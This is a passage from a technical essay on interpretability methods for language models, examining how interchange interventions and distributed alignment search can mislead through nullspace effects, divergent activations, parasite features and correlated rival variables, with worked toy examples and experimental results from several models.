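This is the full effect. A footnote in the reply states that rescaling would make the loss even larger, but it removes the loss altogether. The same calculation for the disputed direction looks like this:

| Direction | Squared length of row-space part | Effect left at that length | Effect left at unit length |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0,1)$ | 0.2 | 20% | 100% |
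| $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ | 0.4 | 40% | 100% |

The two directions have the same row-space part once it is rescaled to unit length, because a network with one output has a one-dimensional row space, so the test can't distinguish them. Without rescaling, it would even favour the disputed direction. According to the reply, the code for the GPT-2 experiments did rescale the parts, so a shortened vector doesn't explain the drop from 46.7 to 13.5 percent. $W_{\text{out}}$ also has a 768-dimensional row space, so different directions can have different row-space parts.

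Rescaling also weakens the objection about natural variation. Suppose $r$ points exactly along the difference $\delta$ between two prompts. A swap along the unit-length row-space part then adds the row-space part of $\delta$, which has the same effect on the block's output as replacing the whole activation. So a direction of natural variation passes the test for that pair, however much of it lies in the nullspace. A direction fails when its nullspace part picks up a difference between prompts but its row-space part doesn't match the row-space part of that difference.

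The toy network doesn't determine which direction is the real one, because we can rotate its hidden space so that $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ becomes one of the axes. That axis then carries the input to the output, and the other two can serve as a disconnected and a dormant unit. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this example. In GPT-2, a rotation like this would have to mix the hidden units of a feed-forward block with the residual stream that bypasses it, so calling the direction there illusory depends on treating the block as a separate component. That seems reasonable to me, because removing or replacing a block is a well-defined experiment and different kinds of component tend to have different functions.

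### Whether 4.2 percent is a finding

Wu and colleagues also argue that there was little to explain in GPT-2. The swap in the feed-forward block changed only 4.2 percent of answers, while the model solves about 91 percent of the task. In their own research, they would have reported this result as a failed search. They add that FLDD can be large even when the model's answer doesn't change. For example, if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the other name has the remaining probability, FLDD is about 50 percent.

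GPT-2 started much further from even, with an average logit difference of about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. Removing 46.7 percent of that difference leaves odds of about 6.5 to 1, which is a considerable change but still rarely alters the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that no single component should be expected to alter the answer, since several heads write the signal and several others read it.

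The reply's own experiments support them on this point. DAS reached an IIA of 70 percent in the residual stream after layer 8, but 0 percent on every individual attention head in that layer. Heads 6 and 10 together reached less than 20 percent, although Wang and colleagues had found them important and removing them did the most damage in the reply's tests as well. A low IIA at one component is therefore weak evidence that the component plays no part. For the feed-forward block, the whole-activation swap and the random weights are better evidence.

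The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Each direction was learned from a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair, so it could have overfit. The result shows only that a swap can make the model return the source's answer. I think Wu and colleagues are right that neither experiment showed DAS producing a high IIA on fresh examples for an illusory direction. But this could still happen, and their reply doesn't show that the model *uses* a direction that works only through the nullspace, rather than just being controllable through it.

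### The residual stream as a safer place to search

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, which every update to a token position passes through. Huang and Hahn followed this advice when they searched for subspaces without using labels. They also expect to avoid the illusion because they look for subspaces that are nearly independent of each other, rather than those with the largest effect when swapped.

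This can also happen in the residual stream. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's film-review experiment, swapping a learned direction had affected the output far more than swapping the whole activation. When they repeated the swap with all later attention patterns fixed as in the base run, the direction's effect fell from 86 to 9 percent of the full change in output, about what swapping the whole activation produces. The direction had worked largely by making the last token attend more to the verb. At the locations where only the learned direction had changed the output, fixing attention removed three quarters of the combined effect.

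They trace the excess to the training objective, because cross-entropy keeps falling as the effect grows, even beyond what the whole activation can produce. To first order, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. When they trained the same kind of direction to match the effect of the whole activation, its effect stayed close to that target.

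By this standard, even the direction that Makelov and colleagues validated has a slightly inflated effect, with an FLDD of 140.7 percent against 123.6 percent for the whole residual stream. But this test compares only the sizes of effects, so it can't identify the right direction. In the toy network, swapping along the disputed direction has exactly the same effect as swapping all three units.

### Measuring how far a swap leaves the normal range

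No input to the toy network produces the activation $(3,2,1)$. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* finds that such activations are hard to avoid. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from $(1,0)$ and the second from $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. Among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the swapped axes guarantee that every swap stays inside the shape.

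To measure the divergence, researchers first collect natural activations that have the values each swap was meant to produce. They then compute the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance one would have to move the points of one collection to turn it into the other:

$$\text{EMD} = \min_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\| h_i - \hat h_{\pi(i)} \big\|$$

Here $h_i$ are natural activations, $\hat h_i$ are altered ones, and $\pi$ pairs them. The baseline is the distance between two samples of natural activations. The distance between altered and natural activations exceeded this baseline for all three methods tested: adding a difference of means, rebuilding activations with an SAE, and Boundless DAS.

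The comparison has to use the whole vector, because an ordinary DAS swap takes the part inside the subspace from one real activation and the part outside it from another, and each part looks normal on its own. Some divergence is also unavoidable if the hypothesis calls for a combination that doesn't exist. For example, a perfect country swap from Paris into Vienna should produce a city in France that is otherwise just like Vienna.

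### Harmless and harmful divergence

A divergence is harmless to a layer's computation if it lies in the nullspace of the next weight matrix $W$, since adding a vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$ to an activation $h$ leaves $Wh$ unchanged. The paper extends this idea to all the computation after the layer, defining $v$ as part of the *behavioural* nullspace if adding it to each natural activation under consideration leaves the output unchanged.

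Whether a divergence matters depends on the claim. In the toy network, an input of 5 gives the hidden activations $(5,0,5)$, while the two swaps gave $(1,0,5)$ and $(3,2,1)$. Both swapped vectors differ from $(5,0,5)$ only by vectors in the nullspace of the output weights, so they produce the same output. Neither divergence matters if the claim is that the hidden layer as a whole passes on the input, but the second matters if the claim is about which hidden unit does so.

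Non-linear networks can go wrong in a further way, which the paper illustrates with a layer of three units. Each unit outputs zero unless its input is positive, and the network reports class A if the sum of the outputs is positive. The third unit computes

$$\max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The third unit is zero for every natural activation. Class A produces $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, each of which activates one of the other two units. Class B produces $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$, which activate none. The difference of the class means is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding it to the first class-B activation gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$, which leaves the first two units at zero but makes the third output 0.5. The network now outputs class A, as intended, but only because of a unit that never responds to real examples of class A.

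Altered activations can also cause problems that the original test prompts don't reveal. In an extended version of this network, a second signal reflects the context and can make the network choose a third class, C. When the context signal is 0.9, all natural activations keep their classes, but the altered one changes from A to C. The intervention would have passed every test with a context signal below 0.75.

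For real models, the paper suggests a rough procedure. The researcher takes the natural activations that have the intended value, finds the ones nearest to the altered activation, and fits a flat surface to them with PCA. The researcher then adds the vector $v$ that separates the altered activation from this surface to many other natural activations and checks whether the output changes. If it doesn't, the divergence is probably harmless in the contexts tested.

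### Training swaps to stay closer to natural activations

The proposed remedy adds a second term to the DAS loss. For each swap, the researcher averages natural activations that have the values expected after the swap, which gives a target $h_{\text{CL}}$. The extra term, called the counterfactual latent loss, penalises distance from this target:

$$L_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac12 \,\|\hat h - h_{\text{CL}}\|^2 - \tfrac12 \cos(\hat h, h_{\text{CL}}), \qquad L = L_{\text{DAS}} + \epsilon\, L_{\text{CL}}$$

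In the toy network, this loss is lowest for $(1,0,1)/\sqrt2$, which is neither of the disputed directions. A swap along it produces exactly $(5,0,5)$.

On the price task from the original Boundless DAS study, small values of $\epsilon$ reduced the divergence without lowering IIA. Suitable targets were scarce because prices vary continuously, so the researchers had to generate extra prompts. This would be a bigger problem for cities, since no prompt can supply a real example of Vienna being in France.

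A modified version of the loss avoids some of this difficulty by comparing only the parts inside the concept subspaces, so the target for "France" could be an average over French cities. The researchers tested it on artificial activations with ten classes and two known features. Used without the DAS loss, it reduced the earth mover's distance along those features from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA stayed above 99 percent. It also gave better results than the usual loss when they learned a map on one group of classes and tested it on another. Across 30 training runs, divergence during training accounted for 73 percent of the variance in IIA on the other group.

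These results make the method worth trying, but the evidence for better generalisation comes only from artificial data. The loss also penalises harmless and harmful divergence alike. A swap that produces activations close to natural ones may still activate a unit that stays inactive on natural inputs.

### Checks to run on a successful swap

The following checks apply to a subspace that already controls the output on held-out prompts:

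| Check | Result that supports the subspace | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| swap the component's whole activation | similar effect on the target attribute | little or no effect |
| swap only the row-space part, at unit length | most of the effect remains | most of it disappears |
| compare natural variation along the two parts | prompts differ along the row-space part | they differ mainly along the nullspace part |
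| repeat the search with random weights in that component | the search fails | it works about as well |
| add the divergence to other natural activations | the output stays the same | the output changes |
| hold later attention patterns fixed | the effect remains | it disappears, but the whole-activation effect remains |

The whole-activation swap should be run first, using only prompts about the target attribute. If it has no effect, either the learned direction works through a pathway the model normally leaves unused, or two real contributions cancel out. Repeating the search with random weights helps distinguish these explanations, because a block with random weights has no learned contributions to cancel.

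The nullspace test works best inside a feed-forward block, where a single matrix reads the activation. In the residual stream, the researcher has to decide which later components to include as reading the activation, and the result depends on that choice. A large nullspace part shouldn't count against a direction unless removing it also removes the effect. Researchers who report the test should state whether they rescaled the row-space part, because rescaling alone changed the toy result from 20 to 100 percent.

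Holding attention fixed also needs care, because a model may really use a concept to decide where to attend, as GPT-2 does with the order of the names. This test counts against the learned subspace when the effect of swapping it depends on attention much more than the effect of swapping the whole activation does. A direction can also pass the nullspace test and still be a parasite feature, which combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output.

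## Swaps that join two unrelated directions

The misleading swap in the toy network needed one hidden unit that affected nothing and another that never varied. A swap can also mislead when the model uses both directions, but for unrelated purposes. Sutter and colleagues call the result of such a search a parasite feature. One of their examples is the carry in two-digit addition, which rotations had failed to locate.

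A thought experiment about English verbs illustrates the idea. A language model chooses between "is" and "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. Suppose it gains an extra neuron that registers whether the subject is masculine or feminine and affects nothing else. A researcher then tests the false hypothesis that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. The search can find a swap that reads gender from the new neuron and uses it to push the activation along the direction that controls the verb's number. After a swap from "the queen" into "the king", the model continues with "are", as the false hypothesis predicts.

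### Reading along one direction and writing along another

A discriminative direction separates the inputs into two classes. Activations for one class all lie more than some distance along it one way, and activations for the other class all lie more than the same distance the other way. A steering direction controls the output. Pushing an activation far enough along it one way produces one answer, and pushing it far enough the other way produces another. In the thought experiment, the discriminative direction separates inputs by gender, and the steering direction controls verb number.

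When a rotation defines the subspace, a swap of one coordinate measures the difference between two prompts along a direction and then adds that difference back along the same direction. If the alignment map can be any invertible linear function, the two directions can differ:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + \big(r\cdot(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big)\,w, \qquad r \cdot w = 1$$

The swap reads along $r$ and writes along $w$. Because $r\cdot w = 1$, the swapped coordinate ends up with the source's value, so this is a proper swap even if $w$ points mostly in a different direction from $r$.

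Suppose that an activation's first entry records gender, around $-1$ for masculine and $1$ for feminine subjects. The second entry steers the verb. Values above 2 make it plural, values below $-2$ make it singular, and anything in between leaves the model's usual choice, which is singular for all the prompts here. Take $(-1, 0)$ as the base and $(1, 0)$ as the source. Swapping the gender entry alone gives $(1, 0)$, and the verb stays singular. Now let $r = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 2)$. The difference along $r$ is 2, so

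$$h_{\text{new}} = (-1,0) + 2\,(1,2) = (1, 4)$$

and the verb becomes plural. The gender entry has the source's value, as it should, but the change in the verb comes entirely from the second entry, which was 0 in both prompts.

### The theorem and its separation condition

Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can always join a discriminative direction and a steering direction if both exist, they don't coincide, and the classes are far enough apart. Every swap then produces the output the hypothesis predicts, whether or not the model connects the two features.

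The separation condition comes from the need to choose a single amplification factor $\lambda$ for all pairs of prompts. It has to be large enough that a swap between classes always crosses the steering threshold, and small enough that a swap within a class never does. For perpendicular directions, this means

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{max}} + \delta_{\text{steer}}}{2\,\delta_{\text{disc}}} \;<\; \lambda \;<\; \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}}$$

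On the left, $\delta_{\text{steer}}$ is the steering threshold, $\varepsilon_{\text{max}}$ is the furthest any natural activation lies along the steering direction, and $2\,\delta_{\text{disc}}$ is the distance between the two classes. On the right, $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ is the smallest distance from any natural activation to a steering threshold, and $\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}$ is the largest difference between two members of the same class along the discriminative direction. The theorem requires the right side to exceed the left so that a suitable $\lambda$ exists.

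Suppose the gender entries in the example lie within 0.1 of $-1$ or $1$, and the steering entries lie between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. The classes are then at least 1.8 apart, so $\lambda$ must exceed $2.5/1.8 \approx 1.4$. Two members of the same class differ by at most 0.2, and every activation is at least 1.5 from the nearest threshold, so $\lambda$ must stay below $1.5/0.2 = 7.5$. The factor of 2 used above satisfies both bounds.

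The proof constructs the map. The map's first row is the discriminative direction, which is the reading direction. When the discriminative and steering directions are perpendicular, the writing direction is the discriminative direction plus $\lambda$ times the steering direction. The remaining rows are perpendicular to the writing direction, so the swap leaves all the other coordinates unchanged.

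Rotations can produce parasite features too, but under stricter conditions. A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, so it can't amplify the difference. In the example, mixing the two entries equally moves the steering entry the most, but only by half the difference in gender, which is 1 and halfway to the threshold. The version of the theorem for rotations therefore requires $\delta_{\text{disc}}$ to be larger than $\varepsilon_{\text{max}} + \delta_{\text{steer}}$. In the example, that sum is 2.5 and $\delta_{\text{disc}}$ is only 0.9. Activations must also vary little within each class along both directions.

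### Making gender control the verb

In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the whole activation, applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates, and then swaps the first of those coordinates. In practice, the linear map stretches the plane by different amounts along two perpendicular axes, so it adds three adjustable numbers, an angle and two stretch factors. Unequal stretching is enough to make the reading direction differ from the writing direction.

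They first tried to reproduce the thought experiment in Pythia-1B, which handles both gender and number well. All the subjects were singular, but the labels paired masculine subjects with singular verbs and feminine subjects with plural ones. They ran the search at the last token of the subject and trained it on 400 pairs of sentences. In some pairs, both subjects had the same gender, so there should have been no change. Training took about two minutes per layer.

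On 50 held-out pairs, the extended map made gender control the verb across many layers, most strongly in layer 4. An ordinary rotation had a weaker but noticeable effect. English verbs don't agree with gender, so there is no reason for a competent model to contain this feature.

In two other models, the same test gives little reason to trust rotations. At its best layer in Qwen2 1.5B, the rotation multiplied the odds of the predicted verb form by about 8, compared with 17 for the extended map. In GPT-2 Medium, the figures were 13 and 12. Sutter and colleagues leave open whether the rotation found a parasite feature in GPT-2, but it did make gender affect verb number. Restricting a search to rotations makes such results harder to obtain but doesn't rule them out.

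### The carry in two-digit addition

Nobody would propose that English verbs agree with gender, so finding that feature does little harm. But the carry is a reasonable hypothesis, because a model could add the ones digits, record whether their sum exceeds 9, and use that record when it adds the tens digits.

The faint signs of a carry that Mueller and colleagues found in a 16-dimensional subspace of Llama 3.1 8B may be misleading. In some of their prompt pairs only the carry differed, so the tens digit of the answer changed whenever the carry did, and a subspace that held the finished tens digit would have passed the test on those pairs. On random pairs, where the carry and the tens digit can vary separately, they report "a total failure". *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that the tanh version of DAS, which had improved the results for cities, did no better on the carry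 than plain DAS.

With the extra stretch, the search appears to succeed. Consider this swap:

| | Problem | Ones digits | Carry | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base | 27 + 64 | 7 + 4 = 11 | 1 | 91 |
| source | 18 + 11 | 8 + 1 = 9 | 0 | 29 |
| base with the source's carry | 27 + 64 | | 0 | 81 |

Without the carry, the tens digits of the base add up to 8, so the predicted answer is 81. Copying the source's tens digit would give 21, and copying its whole answer would give 29. An output of 81 therefore looks like good evidence that the search has isolated the carry.

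Sutter and colleagues trained the extended map on 34,400 pairs at the last token of the prompt and tested it on 1,000 others. It worked best in layer 20, while a one-dimensional rotation failed, as rotations had in the benchmark. Taken alone, these results could mean that Llama stores the carry in a form that the extended map can isolate but a rotation can't.

A variant of the experiment makes that reading much less convincing. The researchers kept the same classes of problem but changed the labels, so that gaining or losing a carry should change the answer by some number from 1 to 9 instead of 10. With a shift of 3, for example, the swap above should produce 88. No method of addition works this way, yet the search reached at least 96.6 percent accuracy for every shift. This is an arbitrary-label baseline like those described earlier, and the real carry labels could beat it by at most 3.4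 percentage points. The result shows that the search would have succeeded whether or not Llama had a carry variable, though it doesn't prove that the original finding is false.

### Mapping outputs over the learned plane

Sutter and colleagues took evenly spaced points across the plane formed by the two coordinates that the map stretches. For each point, they chose a random test prompt, replaced its two coordinates with those of the point, and recorded how the output changed. They measured this change as the new answer minus the old one for addition, and as the shift in the model's preference between singular and plural for verbs.

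The researcher can map the outputs by colouring each point by its effect, then mark where unaltered prompts lie. In both parasitic cases, the two classes of prompt separate along one diagonal, and the outputs change along the other. The prompts all lie in a central region where the output stays the same. A swap changes only the horizontal coordinate, so it moves the activation along both diagonals and out of the central region.

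In the map for genuine number agreement in Pythia, by contrast, singular and plural prompts each lie in the region that produces verbs of the same number, so a single direction can separate both the inputs and the outputs. The learned swap in layer 2 multiplied the odds of the predicted verb form by about 74.

If the model uses a feature, moving a prompt to where the other class normally lies should change the model's output. In the addition map, moving a problem with a carry to where problems without one lie does not change the answer. The answer changes only when the swap moves the problem past that position.

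The prompts' positions are probably a better guide to whether two directions are unrelated than the angle between the diagonals, because stretching a plane changes the angles in it but can't move a prompt from one output region into another. Sutter and colleagues treat perpendicular axes as a sign that two directions are unrelated, but directions that are perpendicular on the map may not be perpendicular in the original activation space.

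### What removing the plane does to addition

If Llama uses the learned plane to carry, deleting the plane should make it worse at addition. Llama normally solves 99.1 percent of the problems. With the plane removed from the residual stream in layer 20, it still solved 98.8 percent. With random planes removed instead, it averaged 99.12 percent over ten trials, with a spread of 0.13 points.

The learned plane may matter slightly more than a random one, since 98.8 is below the random average by about two and a half times that spread. But the difference is about three problems in a thousand. Of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits, 45 produce a carry, so a model that always ignored the carry would get nearly half of randomly chosen problems wrong.

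Llama could normally use the plane but still add correctly when it is removed, either because later components compensate, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, or because the model stores a second copy of the carry elsewhere. A small drop in accuracy is therefore strong evidence that the plane is unnecessary, but weaker evidence that the model normally ignores it. The gender feature can't be tested this way because the model never performs that task.

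### When two directions count as unrelated

Calling a feature parasitic requires a judgement that its two directions have no causal connection in the model. Sutter and colleagues don't define causal independence, which they consider difficult in a deep network. They give two conditions that should usually be sufficient:

- *Independence in the data.* The directions concern unrelated properties of the training data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number.
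- *Independence in the subspace.* Moving along the discriminative direction doesn't change how far the activation must move along the steering direction to alter the output.

Neither condition is necessary. A model may process two related properties separately, or it may offset an interaction between two directions during normal operation.

The gender case is convincing because it clearly meets the first condition. The carry case doesn't meet it, since the sum of the ones digits does determine whether the tens digit goes up. The argument against this particular plane therefore has to rest on the output map, the ablation and the arbitrary shifts. Together they are strong evidence, and the arbitrary shifts are probably the hardest to explain otherwise.

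Llama could still represent a carry non-linearly, as both Sutter and colleagues and Mueller and colleagues point out. Qwen3-4B may be an example. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this model as it added three ten-digit numbers. They argue that it tracks a continuous "carry potential", which it then rounds down to a whole carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the digits below the hundreds add up to 23 + 92 + 36 = 151, so the potential for the hundreds digit is 1.51 and the carry is 1. Activations in the final layer varied smoothly with the potential, and mistakes were concentrated near the points where the carry changes.

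The two problems in the worked swap have potentials of 1.1 and 0.9 on this scale, so they are close together even though their carries differ. But the evidence comes from probes and plots of another model's activations, and doesn't establish that Llama adds in the same way.

Some transformers can learn an explicit carry. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small model trained on multiplication with a space before each digit of the answer. The model uses these spaces to store the incoming carry and predict the next digit. The paper suggests that large pretrained models differ because their training data never required systematic carrying.

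### How parasite features differ from dormant directions

The illusion that Makelov and colleagues described is a special case of a parasite feature. A parasite feature's discriminative direction may also affect the output, and its steering direction may also be active on normal inputs. For example, Pythia can use a subject's gender to choose a later pronoun, and it uses the number direction whenever a subject is plural. The swap is misleading because the alignment map supplies the connection between the two directions.

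This also makes parasite features harder to detect. Sutter and colleagues regard them as a form of the harmful divergence described in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, but the altered activation may resemble those the model often produces for other inputs. For example, a masculine singular subject could have an activation typical of a plural subject. Checking whether the activation looks natural would then miss the problem, and the nullspace test could miss it too.

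Swapping the whole activation would still expose the gender feature. Both subjects are singular, so replacing one subject's activation with the other's should not make the model choose a plural verb. The same check is of little use for the carry, because by layer 20 the last token's activation may already contain the finished answer, which a whole swap would also copy.

Testing on new inputs is less likely to expose this problem than to expose a lookup table, because both directions can generalize fully to new inputs. In another experiment on Llama, the search made a review's topic control its sentiment. The prompts had the form "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding", and the labels linked food to "negative" and entertainment to "positive". Swapping the topic multiplied the odds of the intended sentiment by about 37, even though none of the nouns or adjectives in the test had appeared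 in training.

However, swaps between two nouns on the *same* topic revealed the problem, because they typically changed the odds by a factor of about 4 when they should have had no effect. Including such pairs in the test set takes almost no extra work. A search that satisfies the theorem's conditions would pass this check too, so the more demanding control is to repeat the search with an output that the input feature has no reason to affect. For a country subspace, that could mean training the same kind of map to make a city's country determine whether the next verb is singular or plural.

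## Telling the concept from what correlates with it

The gender swap in Pythia misleads because the model never connects a subject's gender with the number of the verb. A swap can also mislead when it works through a route the model does use, because the variable on that route may be something else that coincides with the concept on the test pairs. That variable could be the model's own answer, the answer to the source prompt, or a property that usually accompanies the concept.

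### A truth subspace that holds the model's verdict

*Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* (ICML 2026) reports that DAS found an "arithmetic truth" subspace in three instruction-tuned models asked to judge whether arithmetic statements were correct. Intervening on this subspace steered wrong answers towards right ones. But on held-out samples, a probe for whether the statement was true performed at chance, while a probe for the model's prediction was perfect. The subspace encoded the answer the model was about to give, whether or not it was correct.

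Swapping in a model's verdict can correct its errors as well as swapping in a truth variable can. Suppose a model wrongly accepts 17 + 25 = 41. If we swap in the verdict from a statement that the model rejects, it will reject this one too, which is the right answer. But whoever chose the source statement and the label supplied the knowledge of which answer was right.

A probe that reads the verdict perfectly can predict the truth as often as the verdict is right. If the truth probe was at chance, the models must have judged about half of these samples wrongly. The test depends on such errors, because truth and verdict are identical on every prompt that a model answers correctly. Discarding wrongly answered prompts, as is common, would have hidden the problem.

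Asking the models to reason step by step before answering improved their accuracy, but the improvement did not come through the subspace. That would be surprising if the subspace held the models' best estimate of the truth. The models may still represent arithmetic truth elsewhere.

Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, found a similar split between dates and durations. They asked Gemma 2 2B questions such as how many days lie between March 15th and June 22nd. A probe decoded the day of the year almost perfectly, but deleting its directions lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. Deleting four directions found with DAS lowered accuracy from 42 percent to zero. The two subspaces were about 88 degrees apart, which is what one would expect of two random subspaces. SAE features near the probe's directions responded to phrases like "month of October", while those near the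 DAS directions responded to phrases like "past 24 hours". The DAS subspace therefore probably represents duration rather than the dates in the question.

### Pairs on which the rivals disagree

To rule out a rival variable, the researcher needs pairs on which it predicts a different output than the concept does, as with the three explanations of pronoun choice. To find them, the researcher lists the plausible rivals, works out what each would produce on each kind of pair, and checks that each rival's prediction differs from the concept's on at least one kind.

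Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, did this for negation. Their prompts contain three assumptions and a claim, such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and "John visited PlaceA". The model has to answer T if the claim must be true, F if it must be false, and U if the assumptions don't settle it. The hypothesis has four variables. The assumption's polarity $p_a$ and the claim's polarity $p_c$ are $+1$ for an affirmative sentence and $-1$ for a negated one. Their product $\rho = p_a p_c$, the relative polarity, is $+1$ when the two agree. The match $m$ is 1 if both sentences describe the same event and 0 otherwise. The answer is

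$$y = g(m\,\rho), \qquad g(+1) = \text{T}, \quad g(-1) = \text{F}, \quad g(0) = \text{U}$$

Of seven models of this size that the team tried, only three scored above 85 percent on all the behavioural tests, and two answered T to nearly everything. The team studied two of those three, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini. Both used the relevant assumption. Adding or removing "not" in that assumption shifted Qwen's preference between T and F 37 times as much as doing so in an irrelevant one.

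Suppose we are looking for the claim's polarity, and the base prompt has "John visited PlaceA" as both the assumption and the claim, so the answer is T. The first three columns below use this base with different sources. In the last column, the base assumption is about PlaceB instead, so the base answer is U, while the source has a matching assumption and the answer F. Each cell gives the output we would expect after the swap:

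| What the subspace carries | Source negates only the claim | Source negates both | Source negates only the assumption | Base has no match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claim polarity | F | F | T | U |
| assumption polarity | T | F | F | U |
| relative polarity | F | T | F | U |
| the source prompt's answer | F | T | F | F |
| nothing | T | T | T | U |

Subspaces that carry relative polarity or a copied answer also pass the obvious test, in the first column. They fail when both sentences are negated, because the source's answer is then T although its claim has the opposite polarity from the base's. All the rivals also fail the test in the third column, except a subspace that does nothing, which fails the first two.

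A swap that copies the source's answer can also look like one that transfers the match variable. We can tell the two apart by pairing the same unmatched base, whose sentences are both affirmative, with a source that has a match but whose assumption contains "not". The source's answer is F. If the swap transfers only the fact that there is a match, the model should combine it with the base's own polarities, which agree, and answer T. If the swap copies the source's answer, the model should answer F.

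### Scoring by the worst control

An average over these pairs can hide complete failure on some kinds of pair. The study used five kinds for claim polarity, the four above and one in which neither prompt has a match. A subspace that carried relative polarity would fail two of the controls every time but pass the other three kinds, for an average of 60 percent. If the kinds were weighted as in training, where 60 percent of the pairs were of the obvious kind, it would score 80 percent.

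Doan and colleagues therefore report the IIA on whichever control a subspace does worst. They learned 64-dimensional subspaces at every second layer, both at the claim's last token and at the token after "Answer:". These are the worst-control scores at the best layers, in percent:

| Variable | Rivals that the controls rule out | Qwen, claim | Qwen, answer | Phi, claim | Phi, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
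| claim polarity | assumption polarity, relative polarity, copied answer | 88.1 | 13.3 | 77.0 | 52.4 |
| assumption polarity | claim polarity, relative polarity, copied answer | 70.2 | 15.3 | 68.3 | 41.7 |
| relative polarity | either polarity alone | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| match | source's polarity, content and answer | 90.7 | 62.9 | 88.4 | 68.9 |

In Qwen, the claim's polarity can be identified where the model reads the claim, but it has largely disappeared as a separate variable by the answer. The subspace learned at the answer still affects the output, since scrambling it did 37.5 points more damage than scrambling a random one, but it no longer carries the claim's polarity. The model has probably combined the two polarities by then.

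Papers should publish every control's score alongside the worst one, because readers can't tell from the worst score alone which rival the subspace carries instead. To find out, they have to compare the whole pattern of passes and failures with the rows of a table like the one above.

The near-perfect result for relative polarity is the hardest to interpret. Whenever the events match, the answer is T if the polarities agree and F if they disagree, so relative polarity cannot be distinguished from the decision between true and false. The controls rule out each polarity alone, but no pair of matching prompts in this task can rule out the decision. A prompt that reversed the meaning of the letters could at least exclude a preference for printing "T", but it could not separate the relation between the sentences from an abstract judgement that the claim is true.

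Another experiment does suggest that the match and the relation interact, though it doesn't establish that the model multiplies them. The base prompt had no matching assumption, so its answer was U. One source supplied a match, and a separate source supplied the relation. The second source also had no match, so its answer contained no T or F to copy. In Qwen, swapping both subspaces gave the predicted F in 92.3 percent of cases and the predicted T in 98.5 percent, compared with at most 2.8 percent for swapping either subspace alone.

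### Reusing the subspace without retraining

A subspace learned on one set of sentences may depend on their wording. Researchers can test this by freezing the subspace and running swaps on different sentences. If they trained a new subspace for each set, success would show only that each set has some subspace that works.

Doan and colleagues trained their subspaces only on "did not", then froze them and tested them on "didn't", "never", "did not ever", "failed to" and "it is not the case that". When the source used "did not" and the base used one of the other forms, swapping relative polarity succeeded in at least 98.3 percent of cases, including those with "failed to", which has no negation word. The subspaces for the individual polarities depended more on wording. With "failed to", the worst-control score for claim polarity at the end of the claim fell from 88.1 to 66.9 in Qwen and from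 77.0 to 59.9 in Phi.

Transfer to new wordings rules out a subspace that detects the word "not", but a subspace that encodes a decision between true and false would transfer just as well. Results on natural text make the decision explanation more plausible. The test used 620 examples from MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled for whether one follows from the other. At the answer token, swaps pushed the preference between T and F in the predicted direction in 84 to 95 percent of cases, although the models answered only 54.8 percent (Phi) and 80.2 percent (Qwen) of the examples correctly. When the answer had to be exactly the predicted letter, with U also available, the success rate fell to between 60 and 83 percent.

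Some of these swaps are easy, because when the source and base have the same relation, the answer should stay the same. The swaps that should reverse the answer are more informative:

| Position of the swap | Phi-4 Mini | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| last token of the claim | 62.0 | 41.4 |
| token after "Answer:" | 84.6 | 91.4 |

Both positions worked almost perfectly on the artificial sentences, but only the position next to the answer works well on natural text. We would expect this if the decision itself is the part that transfers best, but it could also be that the model finishes comparing longer sentences at a later token.

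**A context in which the subspace breaks.** Transfer can fail even with the original wording. In the following test, the base prompt always had a matching assumption. The source either had one too or did not, and its relative polarity was either the same as the base's or the opposite. The cells give the share of swaps with the predicted effect at the end of the claim:

| Source | Predicted effect | Phi-4 Mini | Qwen3-8B |
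|---|---|---|---|
| match, same relation | answer stays | 85.5 | 98.4 |
| match, opposite relation | answer reverses | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| no match, same relation | answer stays | 13.5 | 11.0 |
| no match, opposite relation | answer reverses | 99.6 | 99.9 |

At the answer token, the third row is even lower, at 1.6 and 0.1 percent. A source without a match nearly always reverses the answer, whatever its relation. The last row therefore has nothing to do with relative polarity, even though it looks like an excellent result.

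The training data may have caused this. A fifth of the pairs had an unmatched source with the opposite relation, which should reverse the answer, and none had an unmatched source with the same relation. The search could therefore lower its loss by making every unmatched source reverse the answer. Doan and colleagues accept that another subspace might transfer between the two contexts. It is also possible that the models compute the relation only for events that match, since they don't need it otherwise.

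### Grouping inputs by whether their swaps succeed

The team found this failure because they thought to test for it. *Bucketing the Good Apples* describes a more general way to find where a hypothesis holds:

1. Choose a task and keep the inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate subspace, for example with DAS.
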